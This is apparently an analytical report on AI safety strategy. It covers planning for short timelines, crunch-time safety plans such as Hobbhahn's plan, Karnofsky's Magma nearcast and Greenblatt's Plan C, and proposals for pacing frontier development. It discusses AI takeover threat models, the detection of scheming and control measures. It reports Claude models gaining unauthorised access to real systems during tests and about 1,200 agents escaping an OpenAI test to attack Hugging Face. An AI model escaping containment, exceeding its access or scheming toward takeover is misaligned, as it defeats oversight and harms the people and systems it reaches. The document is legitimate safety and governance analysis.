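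A person should therefore plan for 2027 if she could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that case than in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new projects have grown. Forethought finds that work against takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, direct work has more leverage if automation comes early, and funding has more if it comes late. Work on making the future better in other ways has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

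Forethought calls the note rough and says the same people could easily have found the 2027 future the most valuable if they had made the estimates on a different day. The estimates affect the 30–50% threshold but not the basic point.

The decision also depends on how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk by two percentage points if automation came in 2027 and by one point if it came in 2035. She should then plan for 2027 unless she thinks 2035 is at least twice as likely. The November forecasts from the AI Futures Project favour the early case, so someone who believes them has reason to plan for it both because it is more likely and because her work would reduce the risk more.

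### Spreading the work over several deadlines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that everyone should plan around a wide distribution of dates rather than a single one, partly because well-informed people disagree and many of them are very uncertain themselves. His example is a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 28% chance of AI matching top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.

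Ord thinks governments take the possibility of advanced AI arriving early too lightly, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early arrival when they should only be insuring against it. As a group, they could have some members prepare for an early arrival and others for a later one. Founding a research field, doing a PhD, writing a book and building a movement all need five years or more, and he thinks this community undervalues them.

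Ord's own example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

Much less of the value survives on shorter forecasts. The forecaster in the earlier example had a median critical date two years away, with a log standard deviation of 0.8. Her chances of finishing projects of different lengths in time are:

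| Time until the project pays off | Chance that it is in time | How many times as valuable it must be to match a one-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 96% | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 81% | 1 |
| 2 years | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 31% | 2.6 |
| 5 years | 13% | 6.4 |

On her forecast, the book keeps about an eighth of its value. It could still be the best choice for someone with an unusual talent for it, and a large community should probably have a few such people. But a project that becomes useful within a year or two will be the better choice for most people who share her forecast.

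Another argument for preparing for short timelines first is that it keeps more options open. People can turn to slower projects if the early date passes without incident, but they can't go back and do the urgent work if they spent those years on slow projects. Forethought adds that direct work aimed at an early date also trains researchers who can move on to other problems later.

The option-value argument works well for tasks that people can do equally well later. It works less well for movements, political careers and serial research, where people can't make up for a late start. For example, if a research program takes 25 years because its steps must be done in order, starting five years late delays the result by five years. The argument is therefore a reason to put most people on urgent work, but not all of them.

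Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, thinks people pay too much attention to dates. She argues that a strong intervention works across a wide range of timelines, and that a plan that changes with each new forecast was probably too fragile. Her example is campaigning for a pause in frontier AI development. She has seen people give up projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse.

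She is right that many projects do some good before they are complete. A campaign that gains supporters steadily for four years has done half its work after two. Her objection is less convincing for projects that do good only at the end, such as a book, which does almost nothing until it is published. Even a campaign for a pause has a deadline, since governments have to agree on the pause before the critical date. A forecast therefore affects how soon she needs to win, even if it doesn't change whether she should campaign.

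### Sorting the work

For people who think the critical date is probably one to three years away, these arguments sort the work as follows:

| When | Kind of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | Theory and concepts for judging whether an AI system has good goals | The steps follow one another, and AI's answers are hard to check |
| Start now | Methods for finding errors in AI-written research | People need them before they rely on that research |
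| Start now | Protection of models against theft | It takes time to install, and it comes too late once someone has stolen the model |
| Start now | Laws and international agreements | Extra staff or better AI cannot remove the negotiations and votes |
| Start now | Benchmarks for alignment failures that researchers already know about | AI agents can fix only what they can measure |
| Start now, with a few people | Books, PhDs, new research fields and movements | They pay off only if the critical date is late, but nobody can rush them then |
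| Prepare now | Large-scale use of AI for safety research | The AI is not yet good enough, but integration delays could waste much of its benefit |
| Prepare now | Tests on near-critical models | The models don't exist yet, but people can build and rehearse the tests |
| Prepare now | Research agendas for AI to continue | People can't finish them in time, but can give the AI a starting point |
| Prepare now | Large grants for AI research labour | The money will buy more when AI can do the work, if funders have already agreed how to spend it |
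| Leave until later | Engineering-heavy projects with several months of slack | Better AI will do them faster, and waiting delays the result only a little |
| Leave until later | Most of the search for fixes to measurable failures | AI agents can try hundreds of methods in days, and new models will need new fixes |
| Leave until later | Fixes for failures that nobody has yet observed | People cannot tell in advance what they would have to fix |

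## Planning for the critical period

Much of the remaining work will fall in the critical period, the last months or years before the critical date. In a 2021 essay, *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, Eli Tyre considered the claim that most alignment research will happen then, because researchers will have systems similar to the ones they need to align. If so, he argued, the main task in earlier years is to equip the people who will do this research. They will need access to the most advanced AI, tools for trying out many safety ideas quickly, and positions from which they can get their findings into the systems companies deploy.

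Researchers outside AI companies should probably arrange access to the companies' models first. Companies now use some of their best models internally before releasing them, so a researcher who asks for access only when the critical period begins may spend weeks of it negotiating.

### What changes near the end

AI becomes able to do a lot of valuable safety work at about the same time as it becomes able to cause serious harm if it secretly pursues its own goals. Researchers therefore have to guard against the same systems they most want help from. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a strategy by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a co-author, places both developments roughly at the point where AI triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research.

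Safety work will probably get more attention and money during the critical period. Extra money helps immediately if a team can spend it on computing power, but it helps much less if the team needs experienced staff, because nobody can train them in a few weeks. Officials and journalists will also want explanations from the few experts who are doing the work.

This overload can slow decisions just when they need to be faster. Suppose one team has to approve every risky experiment or deployment. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle, the standard formula for a single queue gives

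average weeks until a decision = 1 ÷ (requests the team can handle per week − requests arriving per week)

If a team can handle ten requests a week and receives five, each decision takes about a day and a half on average. If it receives nine, each decision takes a week, so an 80% increase in requests makes decisions take five times as long. If it receives more than ten, the backlog keeps growing. Preparation can raise the team's capacity. If settling the standard cases in advance let it handle twelve requests a week, each decision would take a little over two days when nine requests arrive a week.

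In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, thinks that AI's effect on humanity may depend on a few important decisions that people make quickly and under pressure. He wants company leaders to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them stop development, and then to look for that evidence. He also wants researchers to decide beforehand which signs of scheming would lead them to retrain a model and which would lead them to discard it.

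### What three plans assume

Hobbhahn imagines an AI company that fully expects to build general AI by 2027 and offers to follow his plan if it causes a delay of no more than three months. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, that alignment research makes no major breakthrough, and that governments do not make major changes. When he wrote the plan in January 2025, his median date for AI that can replace a top researcher was 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate for SAR.

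Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) is a nearcast, meaning it assumes the crucial events happen in a world much like today's. It is about an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special measures to reduce the danger.

Greenblatt grades his plans by how much political will there is and how large a lead the developer has. A version of this list appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises its plans as follows:

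| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The United States and China make a deal they can verify, and delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI development |
| C | The leading developer uses some of its lead for safety |
| D | Developers race at full speed |
| S | Development stops indefinitely |

Greenblatt and his co-author wrote their roadmap for Plan C, in which the leading company is one to twelve months ahead and its managers will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But because they want to win, the managers tend to continue when they are unsure. The roadmap would also suit a government that regulated its own companies as strictly as it could without letting China overtake them.

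Hobbhahn's three-month limit would put his company among the less willing ones in Greenblatt's scheme. Magma may have eight times as long. Much of the difference between the plans therefore comes from how much time each author assumes the developer has, and a company can't get more time just by choosing the plan that assumes more.

### The order of the steps

Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals for an AI company. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to protect its models and algorithmic secrets from theft to the fourth of five security levels set out in a report by the research organisation RAND. It must also ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully. The company would then use this AI mainly for safety research and apply the results to the next system.

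His plan has two layers. The first contains what he considers indispensable: security, ways of monitoring and restricting AI, good tests, and a much better understanding of scheming. The second contains better alignment training, basic research, openness about safety plans, and a safety-first company culture. He compares the whole plan to adding brakes to a car without yet considering seatbelts or airbags.

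Hobbhahn hopes that the first trustworthy AI could compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one year. Greenblatt's estimate in the previous section was much lower, at about six years' worth of research from two years with AI, after losses. If Greenblatt's estimate is closer, Hobbhahn's company may have to move on to the next system with most of the research unfinished.

Magma has to align its own AI and then defend against misaligned AI from other companies, probably by deploying its own. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* argues that this plan treats the situation too much as a competition. It proposes that Magma also help other careful developers align their systems, and that the leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, which might require Magma to keep its own off the market.

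The Plan C roadmap divides the period into four phases:

| Phase | When it begins | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | Prepares while AI is too weak to be a major direct threat |
| Mitigation | AI triples the speed of AI research labour | Limits the danger and gets useful safety work out of the AI |
| Pause | AI could run both AI research and safety research if it were aligned | Stops making AI generally more capable and spends most of its lead on safety |
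| After handoff | The developer considers the AI trustworthy enough | Lets the AI manage further development |

The pause comes late because more capable AI can do more safety research per month. The developer also learns more by studying a system close to the dangerous ones. This reasoning assumes the risk is fairly low before the pause. The roadmap does not state that assumption, so the summary points it out. A developer that can't control its AI well enough even at that stage takes a considerable risk by continuing. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier and still have time for a second pause.

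The developer keeps some of its lead for after the handoff. If it used up the whole lead before then, its AI would have to build the next system as fast as a less careful rival, and would have little time for caution.

### Where the plans could fail

Security is the least certain part of Hobbhahn's plan. He thinks some of the measures a company needs when it automates AI research may take years to develop, although they don't seem urgent today. He also thinks it is probably impossible to implement everything at the highest security level within two or three years. A commenter on his post noted that Google's safety framework put its security below the third level at the time. An employee can also leak an idea for a better algorithm far more easily than a finished model, so protecting models may not be enough.

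Hobbhahn also points out an inconsistency in his own plan. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay more to run models whose reasoning people can follow. He calls the plan a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach and says a better one would state how much risk the company accepts and use safeguards that tend to fail in different situations, so that one could catch what another missed.

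Another commenter objected that Hobbhahn was too pessimistic in saying that a plan missing any item in the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. The commenter argued that good monitoring alone might keep the first useful AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed that he had put it too strongly, and said he meant that leaving an item out would exceed the risk he was willing to accept. So if a company can't finish the whole layer in time, finishing part of it could still be valuable.

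Each condition a plan depends on also makes it less likely to work. Besides his two minimum goals, Hobbhahn lists trustworthy company leaders, no war that disrupts the project, good international governance, and no sabotage of training runs. If each of these six conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. At 95% each, it would be about 74%. These numbers are invented, and the plan could still succeed if one condition failed. But they give some support to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, which recommends looking for strategies that need as few conditions as possible and thinking through several possible futures instead of one.

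Plan C says that its most likely outcome is arguably misaligned AI takeover, because a few months are not enough to make the AI safe with much confidence. It also predicts that real companies will act less sensibly than it recommends, by making AI more capable too fast while keeping people formally in charge for too long. Control would then pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over, because people could no longer follow what was happening.

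The weak point of Magma's plan is that it needs at least six months' warning. A company that realises only three months ahead that it is about to build transformative AI can't use it. Anthropic's acceleration surprised even METR's team, so well-informed people could miss the start of Magma's preparation period.

### Plans that leave governments out

In the first comment under Hobbhahn's post, a reader called Akash pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't react in time. Akash considered that assumption reasonable, but said the plan leaves out work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or to do something useful if it did. A plan built around government action would have very different priorities. People would prepare demonstrations of dangerous AI, find the right experts to brief senior officials, have those experts practise answering objections, and draft proposals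 in advance for officials who suddenly wanted to act.

Akash also asked what the other companies should do if one of them had automated AI research and pulled far ahead. They might join and help the leader, or work together to persuade governments to take the risk more seriously. The other companies would need to think about this beforehand, since they would have little time to negotiate once they were falling behind.

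Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone lay out such a plan in more detail. Writing his own had helped him set priorities, and he thought a similar exercise might help with governance too. He didn't defend the assumption as a prediction. Elsewhere in the post, he says governments might make some voluntary commitments mandatory and require outside audits. The Illinois law, which requires audits from 2028, fits that expectation.

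It is hard to predict whether governments will do more. Akash pointed out that the United States passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that few people had foreseen how much ChatGPT would increase the government's interest in AI. Such a sudden change would help only if somebody had a workable proposal ready. Preparing one might take three people six months, which is a small expense for a company or a funder even if officials are unlikely to ask for it. A company can therefore pay for this work while still planning as if no government will help.

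Another commenter thought that a plan for the first aligned AI needs a way to resolve the rivalry this AI would create between countries, and doubted that any good solution could bypass governments. Hobbhahn's plan barely addresses this because it ends soon after the company has AI it can trust with research.

### Dividing a six-month lead

Suppose a developer following Plan C is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it pauses. Within that lead, it plans three months of safety work, then six weeks of outside checking, and keeps the remaining six weeks in reserve so that the AI can proceed carefully after the handoff.

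The rival then turns out to be two months closer than the developer thought, so the lead is only four months. The safety work and the check together take four and a half months, which means the rival catches up two weeks before the check is finished. Other ways of dividing the time would have had these results:

| Safety work (months) | Outside check (months) | Planned reserve (months) | Reserve with a four-month lead |
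|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In this example, the reserve covers errors in the estimated lead and gives the AI time after the handoff. A developer that wants one month for the AI and thinks its estimate could be two months too high needs to reserve three months, half of its estimated six-month lead. That leaves only three months for everything else, so the pause looks much less generous.

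What the developer can still change depends on when it finds out. With the original division, its choices are:

| When it learns the truth | Months of lead left | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | Plan two months of safety work, one of checking and one of reserve |
| After two months | 2 | End the safety work early, do the full check and keep two weeks |
| After three months | 1 | Shorten the check to a month and keep no reserve |
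| After four months | 0 | Continue level with the rival, with the check two-thirds done |

If the developer learns the rival's true position after two months instead of three, it can keep the full outside check by giving up a month of safety work. It therefore has a good reason to keep estimating that position throughout the pause. It should also decide in advance which part it would cut. Otherwise, it will probably cut the check, simply because the check comes last and the money and effort for the safety work are already spent.

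The developer can limit the harm from a surprise by letting the outsiders work alongside its own staff from the start. If this reduced the final check from six weeks to two, the work would take three and a half months, leaving two weeks in reserve even with the shorter lead.

The lead can also shrink even if the developer estimated it correctly. A six-month lead means that the rival would need six months to catch up at its present pace. If AI makes that pace double every year while the leader stands still, the acceleration formula used earlier gives 12 × log₂(1 + 0.5 × ln 2), or about 5.2 months. If the pace doubles every six months, the rival needs only about 4.6 months, which would use up almost all of the planned six-week reserve.

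The effect of a pause depends on why the rival is closer. If the rival has been stealing the leader's models, its progress depends partly on what the leader builds, so a pause by the leader slows both of them. The roadmap treats an early slowdown as having almost no downside in the extreme case where a competitor advances mostly through leaks. A rival that got closer through its own research will keep going during the pause, so the leader really does have two months less.

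Once the rival has caught up, the developer can continue with an incomplete check or share its safety work and let the rival go first. Suppose it thinks continuing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the rival would run a 40% risk without the developer's methods. Then continuing looks better. But if the rival would adopt those methods and they would cut its risk to 15%, the developer should let it go first. The roadmap considers a version of this choice where a company lets others overtake it and puts all its resources into safety. It expects chief executives to resist, and warns that claiming rivals wouldn't use the methods could be self-serving. The developer should therefore try to find out, before its lead runs out, whether the rival would use them.

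### How fast Anthropic moved people in 2026

These choices assume that a company can change its plans within weeks. Anthropic showed in the summer of 2026 that it could do so with part of its staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing.

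By 31 August, only about a month after its first report, Anthropic was temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026). The company was also planning changes to its models, to how it contains and monitors them, and to the rules for outside testers.

Companies can reassign engineers faster than the engineers can learn the new work. If 150 engineers each needed a month to learn it, they would provide 300 useful person-months in a three-month emergency, or two-thirds of their total time. In a six-week emergency, they would provide only 75, or one-third. Companies could improve these figures by training the engineers in advance, for example by having them spend a week with the security team every few months.

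Security is also one of the easier areas to strengthen in this way, since product engineers already know how to build and repair software. Far fewer of them could move into conceptual alignment research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals require large efforts coordinated across many departments. In an emergency, organising these efforts would probably fall to managers who were already overloaded.

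Anthropic could reassign its own employees without waiting for anyone else, but an outside review took longer to arrange. ITPro reported that at the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR, while OpenAI had already published METR's review of an OpenAI incident. A developer with a six-month lead would do well to choose its outside reviewers, and agree on what they may see, before it starts using up that lead.

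All of this happened after the models had broken into real systems. It is good evidence that a company can respond quickly to a problem everyone can see, but weaker evidence that it would move 150 engineers because of a forecast.

### Mowshowitz's two tests

In November 2026, after the new forecasts, Mowshowitz said that a good plan must not need more time than there would be if superintelligence arrived in 2027, and must have a fallback in case the crucial events take longer. He added that he had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

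Hobbhahn wrote his plan for 2027 when two to three years were left. A company that began the slow security work in early 2025 might pass the first test. One that starts now probably can't reach his minimum level of security in time, though it could still set up monitoring and agree on its decisions in advance. His plan does better on the second test, because security, good tests and readable reasoning would remain useful in 2030. Its main drawback if AI arrives late is that he gave low priority to basic research, some of which needs an early start.

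Magma's plan passes the first test only if the warning comes early enough. In the filtered model described earlier, the median date for SAR was February 2027, which would leave a company that started preparing in November about three months. Karnofsky's plan starts from evidence about what the company is about to build, so if the date were later, the preparation would start later too. But if Magma put its staff on emergency work for a year and transformative AI didn't come, some of them would be exhausted, and the rest might take the next warning less seriously.

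Greenblatt's plans have to take the tests separately:

| Plan | If superintelligence arrives in 2027 | If it arrives much later |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's plan | Fails if the slow security work hasn't started, though parts of it still help | Mostly remains useful, but neglects basic research |
| Magma | Works only with at least six months' warning | Can start later, at the risk of false alarms |
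| Greenblatt's Plan A | Probably too slow, unless governments act almost immediately | Has time to work |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | Can start on any date, but is likely to leave a high risk | The preparation phase lasts longer |

Plan C comes closest to passing both tests because its phases begin when AI reaches certain capabilities, whatever the year. A developer following it needs to know how to recognise SAR, but not whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2032. Passing the tests is a low standard, though, because it only shows that a plan still applies. Plan C can still apply and end in takeover, which it describes as the most likely result.

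Plan A aims for much lower risk, but it needs governments to act before the critical date. A company could prepare for both Plan A and Plan C by following Plan C's phases while supporting the groundwork for a deal. If a deal came in time, the company could switch to Plan A with its security and tests already in place. If not, the company would still have whatever lead it had kept.

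## Ways of adding time and what they gain

Governments and AI companies can also try to delay the critical date itself by pausing or slowing some part of AI development. The time gained can differ greatly from the length of the pause. Delaying one stage of training by six weeks might postpone dangerous AI by two or three days, while a two-week wait applied to every new model might postpone it by a month.

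### The length of a pause and the delay it causes

These estimates come from the AI Futures Model, which Lifland used in December 2026 to assess proposals by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei wants a waiting period, during which a company may not use a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones. The median delays are:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
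|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Research continues more slowly during a waiting period, and the delays add up from one model to the next. Suppose a team needs six months to develop its next model with its old model's help, or four months with its newest model's help. During a two-month wait, the team uses the old model and does a third of the work. The rest takes 2.7 months with the newest model, so the next model arrives after 4.7 months instead of four, a delay of about 20 days. Over six models in a row, the total delay is four months. In a faster takeoff, each new model speeds up research more, so having to use the old one causes a longer delay.

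The short delay of two to three days comes from a one-time, six-week postponement of a single pretraining run, the long first stage of a model's training. The company's other research continues, and engineers can keep improving their algorithms and use the free chips for experiments. What they learn improves the run when it starts, which probably makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

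All of these figures are medians of wide distributions. Those for the 60–90-day wait assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. The AI Futures Model assigned a very low probability to the acceleration its designers now think happened in 2026, so its estimates of delays may be wrong too.

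Even a 90-day wait might not be enough. In the earlier example where acceleration made the safety work eight months late, a five-month delay would still leave it three months late.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

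Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also suggested checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance.

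Companies can't easily agree on a pace for AI development by themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that US courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. An exemption for joint research gives only partial protection, so companies may need the government's help or a new law.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and pace frontier development. Its waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.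 He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, six waits would total 84 days, and the delay could be shorter because research continues during each wait. Lifland calls the commitment "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the method.

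Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country, since that would remove the objection about authoritarian states. He also reports that evaluators aren't getting all the access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Limits on computing power for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into research to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers would have to cut the research share by about three-quarters, but could sell the freed computing power to customers or use it for safety.

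To show that it was obeying the cap, a company would log every job on its chips, classify each one, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Waiting periods need similar records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that without them, a company could break almost any such rule on chips that nobody was monitoring.

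A government could slow the growth of computing power instead of limiting how companies use it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving that growth halves the growth of METR's time horizon. A horizon that doubles every four months would then double every eight. The model assumes that finding better algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, so it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If AI can find better algorithms with few experiments, the delay will be shorter.

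The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a fixed cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research would allow faster progress early on than a cap would, and slow it more later, when the danger is greater. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

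The post also considers limiting risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. With three companies and 18 months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI, this allows a total risk of about 42%, close to the post's target of 40%. If a slowdown lengthened that period to 30 months, the same limit would allow about 60%, so regulators would have to lower it to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. They would also have to trust outside assessors to estimate such small risks correctly.

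### Plan A and the time an international deal could add

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate a longer delay, such as the ten years under Plan A, the US–Chinese deal in the scenario *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

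Such a deal takes longer to set up because both governments have to accept the auditors and the verification methods. In Plan A, technicians modify data centres to run AI models but not train them, and companies publish all their AI research. Inspectors would also have to deal with chips hidden outside the agreement. If governments had prepared none of this, each might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips.

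A long agreement also leaves many chips that nobody is using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, companies could start using them all for that and cause a very fast takeoff. The scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.

Lifland and his colleagues would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers even a temporary pause infeasible, so he disagrees with them about what governments can achieve as well as how much time alignment needs.

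### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, and some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It announced on 18 August that the training pause had lasted two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

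Anthropic's pause delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company said it would wait beyond January if its safety and security work was unsatisfactory. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

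Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Delaying internal use can slow research because staff have to work with an older model. Pausing releases doesn't slow research directly, and the public sees even less of what the company's best models can do.

### Spending a lead now or later

A company that slows down alone uses up some of its lead. If it is six months ahead and pauses for two, its lead shrinks to four months, unless its rivals depended on copying its work. *Slowing AI*, a blog post about crunch time, points out that a company can't use the same lead twice. It argues for saving the lead for the critical period for much the same reasons that Plan C gives for pausing late, which are that researchers will then have better AI to help them and the dangerous model itself to work on.

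The timing of a pause can have a large effect on the margin. In an earlier example, the first near-critical model arrived in month 12 and the critical date was month 24. Eight months of work had to fit between them, so the margin was at most four months. Suppose developers stop training now for six months, but chips keep accumulating and let them catch up quickly afterwards. The near-critical model then arrives in month 17 and the critical date moves to month 27. This leaves ten months between them, so the maximum margin falls to two months. If developers instead pause for three months after the near-critical model arrives in month 12, the critical date is again month 27, but the maximum margin rises to seven months.

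| Pause | Near-critical model | Critical date | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 24 | 4 months |
| Six months now, followed by catching up | Month 17 | Month 27 | 2 months |
| Three months after the near-critical model arrives | Month 12 | Month 27 | 7 months |

The early pause has this effect only if developers can make up much of the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up to roughly where they would have been without it. A cap that rises gradually avoids the sudden ending. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* prefers adjustable limits because nobody knows exactly when the critical period will begin.

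An early pause can still help if the slowest part of the safety work doesn't need a near-critical model. Paul Christiano thinks security is this kind of work. According to the introduction to his lectures, he wants companies to slow down now, probably until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

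His reason is that a company may lose a lot by stopping during an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says that if a company delayed deploying a very powerful system, there is a good chance that someone would steal or leak the system or the techniques for building it. The company would then have used up its lead without making the world safer. If he is right, an early month spent on security is worth more than it looks, because it lets the company use later months for safety work with less risk of theft or leaks.

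A month added near the end is usually worth more if the company can protect its model and the safety work can continue. But the best time to pause depends on which work is behind, and slowing AI now doesn't always rule out slowing it later. *Slowing AI* argues that laws that slow AI now would mostly make similar laws more likely later. It adds that a ban on the largest training runs lets smaller companies catch up, whereas more expensive chips slow everyone about equally, so the leading companies keep their lead.

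The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time an Automated Coder exists, but when its members wrote the post, they disagreed about whether to start immediately. All of them wanted trial runs of moderate pacing, because officials and companies need practice. If aggressive pacing waits until everyone agrees that an Automated Coder exists, more dangerous systems may already have arrived.

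### Whether rivals would catch up

The usual argument against slowing down is competition. A company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers within weeks. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rules that bind every US company reduce this problem but don't apply to Chinese companies.

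But those companies depend partly on US progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates a US lead of four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped.

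The effect of a delay depends on what US companies delay. If they kept improving their models but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have roughly six months less progress to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. This would protect the lead but add no time before dangerous AI exists inside US companies. Limits on computing power add time, though ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the lead.

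Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States' more important advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments. One objection he considers is that China might pool its computing power while US companies could not.

Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If a cap limits US companies to spending 15% of theirs on capabilities research, they have 1.35 units for it. If China spends 64% of its computing power on such research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, it has 0.64 units, less than half of what the US companies have together. But if three US companies split the 1.35 units equally, each has only 0.45, less than a single Chinese project would have if China's companies pooled theirs.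 The numbers for China are invented, but the cap looks much safer if US companies can cooperate or China's companies can't.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts pacing but thinks it would be a mistake to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. This is a good objection to a pause with no plan for ending it, but a weaker one to a cap that the government can loosen if China gets close.

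### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

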